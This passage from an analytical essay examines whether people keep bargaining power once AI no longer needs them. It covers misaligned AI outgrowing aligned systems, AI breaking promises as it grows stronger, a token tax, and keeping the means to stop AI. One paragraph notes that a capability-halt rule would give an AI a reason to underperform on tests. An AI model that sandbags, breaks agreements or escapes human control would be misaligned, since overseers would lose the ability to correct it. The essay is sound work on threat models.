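Customers could also influence which AI systems spread. Mohseni supposes that systems aligned with people leave them some resources, while misaligned ones keep everything and therefore grow faster. If aligned systems leave people 25 percent, and customers and regulators detect 40 percent of misaligned systems and deprive each of half its resources, the average penalty is 20 percent. That is less than the 25 percent aligned systems give up, so it is too small to stop misaligned systems from spreading. A boycott could raise the penalty, but only if customers could tell the systems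 apart.

Refusing to pay taxes would stop working early because governments could replace household taxes with income from AI long before AI could repair its own power plants. People might get by on smuggling and barter for longer, but they would still need land and energy, and AI-run businesses might outbid them for both.

Governments could do more than scattered groups of workers. A law can create a chokepoint that suppliers could not create by themselves, because it stops many of them at once, including those who would rather sell. But an AI company can move to another country, as the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company moved its production to Kuwait. Binder thinks automation would be so profitable that some country would always allow it.

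If AI didn't need people, cancelling its legal rights would work only with enforcement. Turkey used its army to keep the capitulations from returning. A government that relied on AI for enforcement would need those systems to obey it rather than their former owners.

War could still hurt an AI that needed nothing from people, though people would have to survive the fighting. Britain gave way in 1922 largely because its own voters, allies and officials would not support another war, but an AI without any of these might go on fighting until it had lost more than it stood to gain. If people could destroy a tenth of its output this year and that output doubled every year, as in Binder's estimate, the same amount of damage would be only about 1 percent of its output three years later.

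### AI directed by a few people

The heads of a company or government that controlled AI needing few workers might still need other people for reasons unrelated to production. As long as rivals could dispute their ownership of data centers, they would need courts and property registers to uphold it. They might need foreign governments to sell them minerals, or at least not attack them. Unless their systems did everything, they would also need staff who considered the leaders' orders legitimate.

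Rivalry within this group could help everyone else. Canton's government sheltered the Hong Kong strikers partly because it needed their support against its rivals. Two AI companies or two factions of a government might seek the public's support for similar reasons, but only while that support could affect the outcome. If machines did the fighting and the persuading, each side might prefer to spend its money on better machines rather than on winning over the public.

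The leaders would also need one another, and the fewer of them there were, the more damage one refusal could do. A single engineer who knew how to change the systems' instructions could have more leverage than a million protesters. The leaders would have a strong reason to make sure nobody had such power, or only they did. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI may work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise closely, in which case the owners could lose control as well.

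In Mohseni's model, people who fully control an AI replace it as the stronger party, and how much they care about everyone else takes the place of the AI's alignment. This is not hopeless, since many rulers have cared about their subjects to some degree. But everyone else would depend on the goodwill of a few owners and could no longer pressure them by refusing to cooperate.

### Would people still have work worth paying for?

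The economics writer Noah Smith uses the principle of comparative advantage to argue that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI did every task better, because the amount of AI is limited. Suppose a company's AI system earns $1,000 an hour designing drugs and can also do bookkeeping five times as fast as a person. Each hour of bookkeeping by a person frees the system for 12 minutes of drug design, worth $200, so the company gains if it pays the person less than $200 an hour.

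But suppose the company can get as many extra systems as it wants for $10 an hour. Those 12 minutes then cost it only $2, so it will not pay a person more than that. Mohseni notes that Smith recognizes a similar exception. If companies can turn energy into more computing, they could profit from taking energy that people need to live. Smith's argument therefore depends on AI staying scarce. Binder expects that AI would not stay scarce, because an automated economy could keep making computer chips.

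Comparative advantage means only that people add something, so it also does not show that refusing to cooperate would give them much power. In Mohseni's model, what they add can be too little to leave them better off than before AI.

### Would law protect people who had nothing to withhold?

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems rights to own property and make contracts. People and AI could then trade repeatedly, and each side would have a reason to keep its promises to keep the trade going. The economist Robin Hanson similarly hopes that people could live on income from property under laws that they and AI both accept.

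Mohseni replies that the prospect of future trade protects people only while the AI gains more from trading than from breaking its agreements. Salib and Goldstein themselves set aside the most capable systems, which might need nothing from people. Turkey agreed to pay its old debts after 1923 largely because it wanted Western trade and credit. An AI that wanted neither would have less reason to keep its agreements.

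Property law might still hold if AI systems needed it to settle disputes among themselves. They could hardly cancel everyone's shares in a company without making their own less secure. This may be the best argument for relying on law, but laws can treat groups differently. The Ottoman capitulations protected foreigners' property for centuries while giving Ottoman merchants worse terms. If AI systems enforced the law, people would be relying on those systems to care about them or to have limits that the systems could not remove.

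### Would an AI that needed nothing leave people alone?

Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. It would not have to force them to work, and satisfying them might take few resources. Mohseni partly agrees. If the AI could get all it wanted without taking anything people had, people would lose nothing when bargaining broke down. He thinks the danger comes from AI that always has a use for more land, energy and materials. Such an AI could leave people poorer by outbidding them, without attacking anyone.

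How much an independent AI would have to care about people depends on what it gives up for them. Suppose it could use all the resources to produce κ units of what it wants. Leaving people the share x_h that restores their earlier payoff, b_H, costs it κx_h units. If it gives people's payoff a weight of α and its own goal a weight of 1 − α, it will leave them that share only if

αb_H ≥ (1 − α)κx_h

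Rearranging gives

α ≥ κx_h / (κx_h + b_H)

In the earlier example, x_h was 0.25 and b_H about 0.63. An AI would need an α of at least 0.28 at κ = 1, 0.80 at κ = 10, and about 0.98 at κ = 100. The numbers depend on the units, but the required weight gets close to 1 as long as the AI's use for resources keeps growing faster than people's.

An AI would not need to care about people nearly as much if its goals were limited, or if its technology let people live well on a shrinking share of resources. Mohseni concedes both points but doubts that people's need for land, food and energy can shrink indefinitely. Nobody knows what future AI systems will want, so Barnett could be right about some of them. People who also want to be able to correct an AI's mistakes would need it to care enough to accept correction, even if keeping them fed and housed took almost none of its resources.

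### Promises from a party that is growing stronger

The objections that rely on trade or law also have a timing problem, which Mohseni models in two periods. At the end of the first, people can halt development and keep the current arrangement. If they let development continue, they will have to bargain again with an AI that is more capable and needs them less.

Suppose people's payoff is now 0.65, slightly above what they had before AI, and the AI produces 50 units. If development continues, the AI could produce 1,000 units with all the resources. If it left people 30 percent of the resources, it would have 700 units, and their payoff would rise to about 0.70, as long as AI still made resources four times as productive for them. Both sides would prefer this to halting development. But an AI that neither needs people nor cares about them will have no reason to leave them 30 percent. If people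 foresee that, they should halt development, and both sides lose the better outcome.

A promise that the AI could not later break would solve the problem. People would have to secure it while they could still halt development, because afterwards they would be negotiating from a weaker position. The promise would also have to hold even if the AI became much better than people at finding ways around it.

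The history of foreign financial control gives little reason to trust such promises. The Ottoman Empire cancelled the capitulations once the European powers were too busy to enforce them, and Iran later ended its own. People would be asking AI to keep honoring terms after a much larger change in power.

A tax is easier to promise early because people can set it up while ordinary companies still run AI. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a percentage tax on the value of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, when companies sell AI services. Cloud computing companies would check the amounts, and the money would go to the country where customers used the AI. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax while they still have a reason to look after citizens.

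The tax would apply to sales to final customers but not to sales between businesses. It would raise money while people remained the main consumers, the period Irwin and colleagues consider, but very little if AI companies sold mostly to one another. Governments would have to extend it to business purchases before that happened, despite resistance from companies that might already be their largest source of revenue.

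### Measuring dependence and keeping the ability to impose costs

Mohseni proposes tracking how much AI still depends on people, as well as what it can do. A rule that halted AI at a certain level of capability would give a capable system a reason to do badly on tests, even if the system meant people no harm. Measuring dependence would mean finding out how much of the labor, chips and electricity behind AI still comes from people, and how long it would take to replace what they provide.

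Companies could run part of a factory or data center without staff for a week and record what failed. Outsiders would need to check the results, since a company might want to look more automated to investors and less so to regulators. Governments would probably have to compel companies to take part, much as Texas compelled answers to its questions by making grid connections depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labor and capital, and counting the major company decisions that AI makes. These measures might not catch the first moment when AI could manage alone because, as Cotra notes in Planned Obsolescence, nobody would hand over a whole industry to machines that could only just run it.

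Mohseni also wants people to keep the ability to impose costs on AI if bargaining fails, since this would be their only leverage once AI stopped needing them. This would mean keeping the legal authority and the practical means to stop AI systems or cut off their resources, without relying on those systems to carry out the order. People would have to test these means regularly and expand them as the AI economy grew. Keeping this ability might also provoke the conflict it was meant to prevent.

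If a few officials or one company could stop everyone's AI, they would have the kind of power that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about. Several institutions would therefore have to share that power, and they would have to agree quickly enough for the threat to be believable. Governments would also need to cooperate, because one that stopped AI alone could lose the industry to its neighbors, as Iran lost its oil sales in 1951.
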